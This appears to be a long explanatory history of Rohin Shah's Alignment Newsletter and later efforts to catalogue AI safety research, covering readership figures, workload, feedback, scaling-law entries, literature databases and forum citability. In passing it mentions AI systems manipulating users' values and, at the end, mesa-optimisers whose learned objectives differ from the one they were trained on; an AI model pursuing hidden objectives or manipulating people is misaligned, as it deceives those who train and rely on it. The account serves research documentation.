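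These entries suggest that Shah objected freely to arguments and assumptions when he could do so mildly or admit that he might be wrong. Subscribers could not see what he had left out, so when he gave a weak paper a short, polite opinion, they could not tell whether he thought well of it or had saved harsher criticism for CHAI's edition. That edition helped only about one research group, whereas a journal referee's private report goes to the author and to an editor who acts on it.

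### Who subscribed

By 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over 50% of them (about 450 people) typically opened an issue, and between 10% and 15% (about 90 to 130) clicked on a link. Shah understood these rates to be very high for a mailing list, though he suspected that the comparison included shops, which have reason to send many emails that go unopened. Both rates had fallen since the first issues, probably because the keenest readers had signed up first, but more people were opening issues and clicking on links. Other people read the newsletter on the Forum, LessWrong or Twitter, and Xiaohu Zhu had begun to translate it into Mandarin.

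Most weeks brought up to 25 new subscribers. Shah listed the seven weeks that brought more.

| Between issues | New subscribers | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 139 | The first announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 77 | He could no longer remember |
| 16 and 17 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters |
| 17 and 18 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's choice of issue 13 as a featured post |
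| 18 and 19 | 37 | Lingering effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 36 | A blog post by Rosie Campbell |

These weeks account for 520 of the year's 887 new subscribers, so the remaining weeks averaged about eight each. Apart from the announcement, Shah did nothing to publicise the newsletter. He relied on recommendations, some of them from colleagues such as Campbell, who also worked at CHAI and praised the newsletter's summaries and "thoughtful opinions" in *Ai Newsletters* (2018). Growth continued without such help, and the list had passed 2,600 by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment Newsletter*.

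Shah did not know who most of the subscribers were. He estimated that even if most researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random, and found that he had met eight of them and heard of two more.

| Category | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
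| People he could not easily find | 5 |
| Members of the existential-risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI start-ups | 2 |

Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many alignment researchers belong to the community concerned with them. Four out of 25 is 16%, which suggests about 142 such people among the 889 subscribers. With so small a sample, however, the true number could be very different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out the range. It includes every true share that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n* people, its limits are

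(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Putting in *p* = 0.16 and *n* = 25 gives 6.4% to 34.7%, or roughly 57 to 308 subscribers. Shah's estimate of 100 to 200 researchers fits comfortably inside this range, but so do much smaller and larger numbers. The sample therefore can't show whether nearly everyone in the field subscribed or only about half of it did.

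The evidence about outsiders is better. The same calculation for the six researchers with no obvious interest in existential risk gives a best estimate of 213 subscribers, with a range of about 102 to 386. Even the low end is as large as the Forum founders' estimate of the whole alignment field. Shah had written for technical safety researchers and assumed that readers shared their jargon, so he was surprised that others found the newsletter valuable. He thought it might be easier to follow than he had assumed, but he also considered that the summaries might give readers an illusion of understanding, or that people might enjoy feeling part of an elite group that knew the jargon.

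A commenter on the retrospective tried to explain the number of subscribers using a survey of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The survey got about 2,500 responses. The commenter took this to be between 10% and 70% of the movement, and put the movement's size very roughly at 10,000 people. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, and the commenter guessed that half of these might want a career in it. After rounding, this came to 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah thought the figure roughly plausible but would have guessed 100 to 200 people trying to enter the field. The match is weaker than it looks, because the commenter's range for the movement's size gives anywhere from about 290 to 2,000 career-seekers.

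### What it cost

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, or 700 to 800 hours over the year. After Ngo and Hendrycks joined, they added a combined two to five hours per issue, but Shah's own hours hardly changed because the summaries had grown more detailed.

Part of this was reading he would have done anyway. At first he wanted to read and summarise many papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. By 2019 he was less keen on reading so widely, and it added eight to ten. He estimated the extra time over the year at 300 to 400 hours, about as much as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

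The newsletter would have to save each researcher only a little time to make up for the time spent producing it. Including the work of Ngo and Hendrycks, it took roughly 10 to 15 extra hours a week in 2019, or six to nine minutes for each of 100 researchers. Reading an issue also takes time, and GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists issue 37 as a ten-minute read. If everyone's time is equally valuable, an average saving of about 20 minutes a week per researcher would therefore be enough, and rightly deciding not to read a single paper could save more than that. It was hard to find out whether 100 researchers were actually using the newsletter this way.

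### Benefits without feedback

Shah listed five possible benefits:

- Technical researchers would know more about parts of the field outside their own.
- Newcomers could build up knowledge without needing a mentor.
- Other AI researchers would think better of AI safety, because the newsletter discussed current AI work competently alongside speculation about the future.
- Shah and CHAI would gain a reputation that gave people good reason to listen to them.
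- Subscribers who worked on neither long-term safety nor AI policy would get something out of it, though Shah did not know what and counted this as zero.

He had started the newsletter for the first of these and still thought it the most important, but it was also the one he was least sure about, because readers hardly ever commented. Apart from one person at CHAI with whom he talked often, he heard something about the newsletter's content once every three or four weeks. He wrote that it was "entirely possible" that the newsletter only improved reputations and didn't broaden researchers' reading at all, in which case it would not have been worth his time. But he received enough thanks from people in the field to believe that it was probably worthwhile.

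LessWrong's comment counts support his claim. The series index, *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), shows no comments for 34 of the first 52 issues. The other 18 drew 67 comments in total, including Shah's replies, and issues 13 and 48 account for 26 of them. Issues drew comments more often in 2019, when 11 of the last 14 had at least one, compared with seven of the first 38.

The silence was hard to interpret. Readers might have treated the newsletter as a list of links, which leaves little to discuss. Or they might have agreed with everything, in which case Shah wondered whether he was telling them anything new. He thought he was most likely telling people things they hadn't known but accepted once they read them. This also worried him, because he doubted that people learn much from ideas they accept so easily.

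A reader who had commented on several issues gave a more practical explanation. Email subscribers would never see a comment, and people who came across the newsletter on LessWrong or the Forum might not care about the paper a commenter wanted to discuss. The reader added that Shah avoided strong negative opinions, which was sensible for a newsletter but made it less urgent to correct anything. The reader suggested giving each important paper its own Forum post, with Shah's summary and opinion, so that people could discuss it and perhaps correct him before the email went out. Shah thought this worth trying but expected few other people to comment.

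When people did reply, the results were useful. LessWrong's editors featured issue 13, mainly because they were pleased that the newsletter existed, and it drew 12 comments. In one, Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to Shah's entry on *Optimization Amplifies*, a post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant had argued that powerful optimisation makes extremely unlikely outcomes nearly certain. For example, the largest of a million draws from a normal distribution will almost certainly be at least four standard deviations above the mean, where a single draw hardly ever falls. Garrabrant concluded that aligning a powerful optimiser requires the deep understanding that mathematicians seek. Shah accepted this for a superintelligence, but noted that people keep each other in check without understanding how minds work, and perhaps could continue to as AI systems became more capable.

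Bensinger disagreed about where the difference lay. He thought that securing software against clever people took the same kind of approach as securing it against a superintelligence, and that failures against people tended to do much less damage. Shah agreed. He added that his real doubt was whether the AI systems people deployed would look like single agents pursuing fixed preferences, but that he could not yet explain this doubt well enough for a comment. An author might hope for this sort of exchange with a good referee, but it took place in the comments on a web page that email subscribers had no reason to open.

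Shah could send corrections by email. In issue 37 he discussed two posts by Wei Dai, who was worried that AI systems might manipulate people into adopting different values. Shah said he didn't see why this deserved more attention than the other harms that competing AI systems could do to each other's users. Wei Dai replied that superintelligent systems might be very good at cooperating, which would remove most of the other dangers, but that the terms of their cooperation would reflect who had more power, and this might favour systems with simple values over those with properly complex ones. A commenter asked whether Shah could tell his subscribers, most of whom probably weren't following the discussion. The next week, *Alignment Newsletter #38* had a section called "Previous newsletters", in which Shah repeated his earlier doubt, summarised the reply and called it plausible. The correction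 reached the same people as the original opinion, which corrections in journals often don't, but it depended on someone replying.

Shah had announced an earlier feedback survey in the tenth issue, but the link didn't work, and he apologised in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018). The retrospective came with another survey and a separate comment thread for each of his questions. It collected 31 comments, nearly half as many as the previous 52 issues combined.

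The people who answered there valued the newsletter, but few sounded like the technical researchers Shah was trying to help. One was a self-described layman who worked on infrastructure for researchers and read it now and then to follow overall trends. Another, not yet seriously involved in AI research, wanted to be able to catch up from the archive in a few years. A second-year college student laughed at the suggestion that some subscribers enjoyed feeling part of an elite, and admitted, "yeah, that might be me at this point!" The student also looked up whatever was unclear in the summaries and had begun to build knowledge that way, which is good evidence for Shah's second benefit. The best evidence for the first came from a reader who relied on the newsletter to follow all the research in the field and did not know how else to find the relevant papers and posts.

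These readers chose to respond, and people who found an issue useless had little reason to write. Shah pointed out that skimmers probably far outnumbered careful readers, so a few comments from skimmers didn't mean there were no careful readers. He also knew of few mistakes he had made, which he attributed to the lack of feedback rather than to having made none.

### The risk of an information cascade

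The newsletter's popularity with researchers could do harm. Shah believed nearly everyone in the field read it. Suppose he wrote that a paper's method would not work, and 30 researchers in other areas took his word for it. A newcomer who asked five of them might mistake their answers for five independent judgements, when all came from one person who had read the paper in an afternoon. Everyone would then be more confident than the evidence justified.

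Shah was not too worried, he wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, because each issue covered so much that some readers would always forget any given idea. He argued that only a big idea he repeated often could spread this way. His best example was his opposition to what he called the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", after Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is roughly the picture of advanced AI as a single, vastly superior agent that pursues a fixed goal. Shah had argued against it for a year, and it still seemed common among researchers. He would also have been surprised if researchers adopted a whole paradigm only because others had, though he thought they might give other people's views too much weight.

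Shah repeated his views within a single issue. In issue 13, one opinion argues at length that powerful AI systems probably won't look as if they are maximising an explicit goal, and two others express related doubts. The older picture of AI as an explicit goal maximiser survived, which shows that readers didn't simply adopt Shah's views on a question they had already thought about. It is weaker evidence about the case that worried him most, a technical judgement on an unfamiliar subfield where readers had no view of their own.

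One commenter thought the risk very low. Readers could see that the opinions were Shah's own, so they were unlikely to accept them uncritically, and people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. The commenter also argued that agreement was not a bad sign in itself, because if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, either the field was settling nothing or the newsletter was leaving out the ideas that deserved acceptance. Shah replied that he would be happy for people to accept his opinions when he was right, but that the question was what happened when he was wrong. He pointed out that readers accept journalists' opinions uncritically even when those opinions are clearly the journalists' own. Those readers are mostly not experts, but a researcher reading about someone else's subfield is in a similar position. He agreed that the field's awareness of the problem helped,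 and called it his main reason for not worrying more, but he was not confident it was enough.

Neither of them pointed to an actual mistake that had spread through the newsletter, so the argument remained theoretical. Shah's safeguard was also one-sided, because leaving strong criticism out of the public edition kept his unfair criticisms from spreading but not his overly generous opinions. Authors had little reason to complain about praise, and the frequent commenter had explained that other readers felt less need to correct a newsletter that attacked nobody. If the newsletter did mislead the field, it probably did so more by making weak work look sound than by making good work look bad.

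The commenter suggested having more people write opinions, ideally two on the same paper. If the two writers disagreed, readers would see that they had to look at the evidence themselves. More writers would also help with the workload, which was growing quickly after the Forum's launch. In April 2019 Shah considered paying people to write summaries, or letting anyone submit them while he wrote the opinions. He expected coordination and quality control to be difficult, and was inclined to cover a smaller share of the research instead. But in September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that the newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process for new ones, and that everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

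## Keeping a record of the literature, 2019 to the present

Shah saw the weekly email as only a list of changes to the newsletter database, a public spreadsheet of every summary he and his helpers wrote. Non-subscribers could use the spreadsheet to look up what alignment researchers had written since 2018.

### Searching the spreadsheet

Each row of the spreadsheet covered one paper or post and had to contain everything needed for its entry in the email: the title, authors, subject category, summary, any opinion, the summariser's name and any further reading. The spreadsheet also linked summaries to the newsletter issues they came from and included a few papers that had never been in an email.

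In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah suggested three ways to use the spreadsheet. A researcher starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant categories to choose what to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title and read the summary first. Someone interested in an idea could search for related words. This worked best for ideas from blogs and forums, because Google Scholar was better for academic ones.

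Suppose a researcher wants to know how large a language model to train with a given amount of computing power. The formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used are called scaling laws, and issues 87, 125, 140 and 173 all covered work on them. Issue 173 has an entry on a paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which also appears in the notes to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, where Robert Miles read the issues aloud. The entry assumes that the best number of parameters *N* and the best amount of data *D* both grow as powers of the computing budget *C*:

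*N* = *kC*ᵃ and *D* = *mC*ᵇ,

where *k* and *m* are constants. The computing power needed for training is proportional to *N* × *D*, so *a* + *b* must equal 1. To find *a*, Hoffmann and colleagues took a fixed budget, trained models of different sizes with it, and fitted a parabola to their errors. The lowest point of the parabola gave the best size for that budget. Repeating this for other budgets gave *a* = 0.49, and two other methods gave 0.50 and 0.46. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, then ten times the computing power calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much data.

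A cross-reference leads to the earlier paper in issue 87, which had estimated *a* at 0.74 and *b* at 0.26. On those figures, the model should be 5.5 times as large but have only 1.8 times as much data. The newer entry also gives a reason to prefer the newer estimate. Hoffmann's team trained a model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla took the same computing power to train and did better on a wide variety of measures.

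In his opinion section, Shah then discusses what this means for forecasts of advanced AI. A forecaster who extrapolates from past progress should expect it sooner, since the same budget now produces a more capable model. The "biological anchors" method, which issue 121 had covered, starts from an estimate of how large a model would have to be. Training a model of any given size now seemed to take more computing power than before, which could make that method's forecast later. The researcher learns all this in a few minutes without opening either paper.

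The entry also contains a mistake. In the podcast's version, Shah writes that existing models are "significantly overtrained", but Hoffmann found the opposite, that they were too large for the amount of training they had received. A careful reader could work this out from the figures that follow, but someone who skipped them, as Shah said readers safely could, might remember the result backwards.

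Shah used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper. He expected it to be less useful to other people, who read less and did not know his categories as well, though they could discover things in it because they had not put them there themselves.

The spreadsheet's main gaps were agent foundations, which Shah had often skipped in the newsletter, and work from before 2018, which it did not cover systematically. "Logical Induction" (2016) fell into both gaps, so a newcomer was especially unlikely to find it there.

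In the EA Forum comments on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader thought that an exhaustive public database would be valuable, but wondered whether an AI company already had one in-house. Shah was 95% confident that nobody did. He planned to keep adding links to everything he found, but he would not summarise it all, because he thought a full-time researcher did more good by doing research. Another reader suggested a small publishing organisation with a full-time editor, funded by a grant or paid subscriptions. Shah replied that working on the newsletter full time would roughly double its length, and people already didn't read all of it. This was a good argument against a longer email but a weaker one against a fuller spreadsheet, which nobody had to read from start to finish. Shah did not think a more complete spreadsheet was worth the trouble of managing more writers.

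### From advertisements to explanations

By April 2021, when Shah looked back on the newsletter again, he had changed how he wrote summaries. He distinguished between advertisements, which give a paper's problem and results so that people can decide whether to read it, and explanations, which also teach the main insights so that people don't have to read the paper. Explanations are longer because they need examples and definitions of jargon. He had been writing more of them, and he gave some subjects a whole issue, including Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

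He also covered fewer items, although researchers were publishing more. In 2018 his views on alignment had changed every few months. They settled soon after the first retrospective, and he became more confident about what other researchers needed to know. He now chose articles partly by how well they fitted his understanding of the field. He thought other researchers would have chosen quite a different set, especially from the academic literature, and that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview.

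This change probably harmed the database more than the email. Subscribers got better explanations of fewer things, and could look elsewhere for the rest. Someone searching the database for a subject might find nothing and conclude that nobody had worked on it. Early on, a paper missing from the database was usually one that Shah had not come across or had not understood. By 2021 he might have read it and decided that it did not matter, and the spreadsheet did not record such decisions. Row counts by subject would be a poor measure of how the field had changed, because they also depend on Shah's interests.

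Shah warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He admitted he often misjudged a paper's importance, even by his own standards. He also chose articles for what other researchers could learn from them rather than for how much good they did. A small improvement in how AI systems learn from human feedback might be very important to the world but teach other researchers little. He recommended that busy people read only the highlights, or keep the database open and search it whenever they came across an interesting paper.

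After a call for contributors in August 2019, Shah took on six more writers, which made nine besides himself. They were easier to train than he had expected, and they got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues. Most of the new writers produced a fair number of good summaries and then stopped. By April 2021, more than half of the nine had stopped writing, and the rest contributed only occasionally.

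Shah still considered the recruitment a success. He would have had to find new people regularly to keep it going, but he chose not to because a newsletter about his own views, with fewer items in each issue, needed less help. He remained willing to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

### Twice the opens, the same clicks

The mailing list had nearly tripled in two years without any publicity, but a smaller share of subscribers opened each issue or clicked on a link.

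| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People clicking per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |
| Clicks per 100 opens | about 20–30 | about 10 |

The last two rows depend on the click rate being a share of all subscribers, as the open rate is. If it is, the number of opens doubled while the number of clicks hardly changed.

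Shah was not worried, and he had good reasons. Readers who have understood a paper from his explanation have less need to open it, and an issue with fewer items has fewer links that might interest them. Some people also lose interest in a newsletter without unsubscribing. The low click rate was consistent with his explanations working, but also with the 500 additional people only glancing at the email. To tell which was happening, he would have needed to know whether the people who clicked in 2019 were still clicking in 2021, and whether those who had stopped were still reading.

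Opens are also an unreliable measure of reading. At the beginning of the pandemic, the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, never in between, and Shah had no idea why. Readers are unlikely to have lost and regained interest every other week, so the cause was more likely how email programs delivered the issues or counted opens. Even a correct count would have included people who opened an issue and closed it at once. The figures do show that the newsletter kept attracting new subscribers, but Shah was as unsure in 2021 as in 2019 about what it did for researchers.

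### How the newsletter stopped

Issue 171 came out as a podcast on 23 January 2022, and issue 172 did not follow until 5 July. Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind, titled it "Sorry for the long hiatus!" and explained that he had been very busy and, "realistically", also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to resume but could not promise a weekly issue. Issue 172 contained only competitions, a survey and job advertisements whose deadlines had not yet passed, with no research summaries. Issue 173 followed on 21 July with the entry on scaling laws and several others, mostly about papers that had been out for months.

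It was the last issue, and both the podcast and Shah's index of the series end there. The reasons he gave for the gap before July probably also explain why no issues followed. In 2019 he had made a rolling commitment to always continue for at least three more months, so that if he decided to stop, he would have time to work out what should happen to the newsletter. The gap in 2022 does not look like a planned handover.

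Money alone would not have ended the newsletter's dependence on Shah. Summarisers could already choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt of FHI and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had taken over the publishing, but Shah still had to read, choose and form opinions. Another editor could have continued the broad list of short summaries and links from 2018. By 2021 subscribers were getting one researcher's view of the field, which only Shah could continue. The change had reduced his work but made the newsletter harder to hand over.

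When readers urged Shah in 2019 to set up an organisation, he could not see enough benefit to justify the effort. An organisation would have made someone responsible for finding his successor, though it is less clear whether there was anyone to find. In a 2023 discussion, one commenter thought that part-time staff without Shah's level of competence could produce a newsletter for the Forum. Another replied that summarising well is really hard, and that having interesting opinions about the papers is harder still. Shah's experience with contributors supports both commenters: he trained people to write good summaries quite easily, but he did not find anyone to take over choosing what to include.

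Other people did start newsletters. *Newsletters*, a LessWrong page by Multicore and Shah, described Shah's as the most prolific on the site. Later posts under the same heading include Quintin Pope's round-up of alignment papers, which reached at least a fourth issue, and the ML Safety Newsletter, where Shah's former contributor Dan Hendrycks moved his efforts. One reader wished somebody would put the ML Safety Newsletter's summaries into a spreadsheet like Shah's. A new newsletter could replace the weekly emails fairly quickly, but a searchable record would have had a gap unless someone also went back to fill in the missing months.

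### Reviews and a bibliography

The newsletter's weekly summaries did not show readers which work had turned out to matter. In 2019, one reader asked Shah for a yearly or quarterly overview, partly to see whether he still thought the same papers were important a year later. Shah said he might write one every 25 issues. In early 2020 he reviewed two years of alignment work, and issue 84 covered the review. It let him reconsider papers he had first read when he was new to the field, but it still gave only his own view.

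The donor Larks provided a second record of the literature, in a review and charity comparison that had come out every year since 2016. Shah suggested that readers pick the most interesting papers from Larks's review and then look up their summaries in the spreadsheet. The review might also include a good paper on agent foundations that Shah had not summarised. But Larks wanted to help donors compare organisations, so work by independent researchers was less relevant.

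Riedel and Deibel tried to be more systematic in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They aimed to cover nearly all the papers, books and reports that 17 organisations interested in AI safety had produced since 2016, and found about 360. They added about 570 other items, including older work, blog posts and research from elsewhere. They collected titles from existing reviews, including Larks's and Shah's, then emailed the organisations to ask what was missing. Almost all replied. They used a plug-in for Zotero, a reference manager, to fetch citation counts from Google Scholar.

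Riedel and Deibel's rules for what to include were much clearer than Shah's. A work had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI, contribute something substantial to it, and be intended for researchers. They left out a relevant paper if someone would probably have written it without that concern. They admitted that judging motives is subjective, but they did it because a test of relevance alone would have let in every paper on, for example, images designed to fool a classifier. They deliberately set a low standard of quality and did not require peer review.

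Because the database covered one set of organisations consistently, they could also count, and the counts for technical safety were puzzling.

| Technical safety research in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from anyone | 92 | 82 |
| Total with web content included | 125 | 161 |

The fall is more surprising because the way the database dated papers should have inflated the figure for 2020. When a journal published an older preprint, the database moved the paper to the year of journal publication. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for example, had been available since at least 2017 but was counted as a 2020 paper. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, delays in organisations' records and a shift to blog posts, but found none of these explanations convincing. Work on governance and forecasting had not fallen, though the pandemic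 and the delays should have affected it too.

A shift from papers to blog posts would have been a serious problem for a database built mainly around papers, but its sample of web content was too small and unsystematic to show whether one was happening. Riedel and Deibel called their selection of this content haphazard. It included 106 posts from the Alignment Forum, while the Forum's team counted about 2,000 in the following year, though many of the others would not have met the rules for inclusion. The database also could not record unreleased work. MIRI, for example, had stopped publishing its research by default, and its only new papers in the 2020 data were preprints from several years before.

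Riedel and Deibel thought maintaining the database for a year would be an excellent side project for a graduate student, which is how the newsletter had begun. In August 2021 an app called AI Safety Papers combined the database with Shah's summaries and made them easier to browse, but it did not update automatically. A reader later asked whether Riedel and Deibel planned to update the database, and nobody answered.

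### The shallow reviews

The most ambitious later survey is the annual "shallow review" by Arb Research, funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They started with more than 2,000 links and kept about 700, and the finished review organises about 800. They call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

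An entry covers a research agenda, which may include many papers and several organisations. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is about using simple tools to look inside AI models and solve immediate safety problems, without trying to explain the whole model. The entry explains how this might make AI safer, names some of the people involved and estimates how many work on it. The full review also lists each agenda's recent outputs and has a "graveyard" of projects known to be inactive. Shah's database was better for deciding whether to read a particular paper, while the shallow review is better for finding out what people are working on and whom to ask.

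The number of outputs roughly shows where researchers put their effort. The 2025 edition lists 57 for various kinds of red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find out how they fail. It lists 44 for sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, and 10 for agent foundations. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture work on problems someone can already write a paper about, so these numbers probably understate early-stage theory, which was also missing from Shah's spreadsheet.

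The review also had some errors of a new kind. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work it covered, found that the company's entry listed three outputs with the right links but invented titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with an obvious placeholder link of the sort a language model produces. The reviewers said that they had written the text themselves and had explained elsewhere how they used language models. The commenter noticed the errors because the work was the company's own, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers had spent two hours on each entry but had not checked every title, which they could have done by opening the links.

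Even so, one reader called the review an amazing resource that helped them understand the field every year. The reviewers were thinking of updating it continuously, since a yearly review is always partly out of date.

### Asking an AI to read everything

By 2026, one person with a language model could summarise far more papers than Shah's whole team had. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that a former quantitative trader built within about a month of starting to learn about AI safety. The author first asked Anthropic's model Claude to find as many safety papers as it could, including any in existing lists, and it found about 350. The author then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. Claude summarised and tagged each one, and the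 database soon had nearly 4,000 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the work, and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest.

The author mainly wanted summaries that another AI could search. A researcher describes a project, and the AI looks through all the summaries and decides which papers to read in full. The author had tried asking an AI to search the web for suitable datasets, but the results depended too much on what the search engine happened to return, and many good datasets were in little-known papers. Using the database of summaries, the author found datasets for a project on removing political bias from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. This is good evidence that the method can work, though it comes from the person who built the database.

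The selection of papers is biased, and better summaries would not fix that. A paper gets in by citing work already on the list, so a new approach that draws on a different literature may be left out. Most forum posts lack the citation records the method needs. One commenter pointed out that many very good LessWrong posts were missing. Another noticed that some interpretability work was missing, including everything from the online journal Distill, and the author agreed to look for it. The author also hoped to add posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum but had not yet found a systematic way to choose them.

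Claude also scored each paper for novelty and for how easily someone could apply it, but the author advised readers not to put much weight on the scores. The author had the impression that most of the papers had little substance and existed mainly to advance academic careers. If so, researchers need help choosing papers even more than they need summaries. Shah had made the same complaint about papers written to look impressive, and he responded by adding an opinion. Models newer than those of early 2026 may give better opinions, but someone would have to compare those opinions with researchers' judgements before relying on them.

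A researcher in 2026 therefore has to combine several records. The shallow review is good for finding an agenda and the people behind it, and the Claude database is better for finding papers on a particular method. For work from 2018 to mid-2022, Shah's spreadsheet has a named researcher's opinion of each paper, which the other records mostly lack. There is little evidence of how many people work this way, beyond a few grateful comments and the builders' own accounts.

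Forum posts remain the hardest part of the literature to cover. The best starting point is the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of alignment texts that includes Forum posts. The Claude database's author began using the dataset's code to add the missing posts. The public copy of the dataset was out of date, and the code did not collect comments, where much of the criticism of a post appears. The dataset's maintainer hoped to return to it after finishing two other projects but would not promise to, and admitted to being "the main bottleneck".

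## Making forum research findable and citable

Databases and reviews of alignment research mostly help people who already know that the field exists. Students in other disciplines, and many people who advise governments and companies, are more likely to start by searching Google Scholar. One former research consultant who summarized evidence for governments and companies recalled almost always excluding anything that was not in Scholar or the publication repositories.

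### What a Forum post lacks

New readers can easily find and cite a text if it has four things. A permanent identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), still leads to the text if the website moves. An index such as Google Scholar shows the text in searches and counts the works that cite it. A stable version lets readers check the wording the citing author read. A ready-made reference, often in BibTeX format, saves the citing author from typing out the names, title and date.

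| | Forum post | arXiv preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A web address containing a code for the post, but no DOI | An arXiv number and a DOI |
| Google Scholar | No tags that would tell Scholar the title, author and date | Scholar lists it routinely |
| Stable version | One address, where the author can change the text and title | Numbered versions that all stay available |
| Ready-made reference | None | One that readers can copy from the page |

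*What failure looks like*, a Forum post by Paul Christiano from March 2019, has a web address ending in "more realistic tales of doom", apparently an earlier title. The address still works because it also contains the post's code, so it is a fairly durable identifier as long as Lightcone Infrastructure can afford to run the site.

References to Forum posts can also be incomplete. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Evan Hubinger's post "Clarifying inner alignment terminology" with a URL and an access date, but no publication date. The same reference list gives the month and year of an ordinary blog post by Katja Grace. Carlsmith's reference software probably found a date on Grace's page but none on the Forum's.

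Getting into Google Scholar is not very hard. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist mainly of scholarly articles, which can be drafts or technical reports. The Forum could plausibly meet this requirement, but LessWrong would have difficulty. Visitors must be able to read at least the abstract without signing in, clicking or scrolling. Each page should also have hidden tags for the title, the date and at least one author. If any of these is missing, Google's software ignores the tags and tries to infer these details from the page layout.

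In practice Google seems to be lenient about what it includes in Scholar. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, commenting on the January 2023 post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, explained how to get a personal website into Scholar with about ten tags, which Gwern had copied from a site Scholar already covered. Scholar also indexed posts from the EA Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, without any effort by the forum to be included. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* reports wrong titles in the listings, and a commenter there found about 48 posts in the index. An academic in the discussion thought Google had found them because papers cited them. One of the site's developers considered adding the tags but worried that Google might suspect a mostly non-academic site of spamming. A search specialist was more than 90% confident that it would not.

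Tags would not fix citation counts. Scholar's software looks for a section headed "References" or "Bibliography" that contains formal citations without commentary, but Forum authors usually put links in their sentences. Scholar could still show an idea as uncited even if fifty posts built on it and linked to it.

In August 2022 one of the Forum's developers said the team had nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs before shelving it, and offered to complete it if enough people wanted it. The January 2023 post asked for a citation tool like the one on MathOverflow. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that BibTeX alone would be only mildly useful unless Scholar also indexed the posts. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* later repeated the request for a citation tool, probably in 2026, and someone offered to review and accept the code if a volunteer wrote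 it. The replies also noted that many authors use pseudonyms, which complicates citation because a reference might credit a username.

Yalvacer guessed that this inconvenience explains a good part of why policy reports ignore research on the two sites. It may contribute, but the sites' reputation probably matters more. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student writing a dissertation in 2024 wanted mainstream sources that would justify citing LessWrong at all. Formatting the citation was easier, since another user had cited LessWrong as a blog in Zotero.

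### A paper and a post from 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues avoided most of these problems by publishing *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) twice. They began posting it as a Forum sequence on 31 May, with a post for each section, and put the whole paper on arXiv in June. The paper is about what they named "mesa-optimization", which occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Developers choose a model because it scores well on their objective, but the model may be pursuing a different one that happened to give good scores during training. The paper examines when training will produce such models and what their objectives will be.

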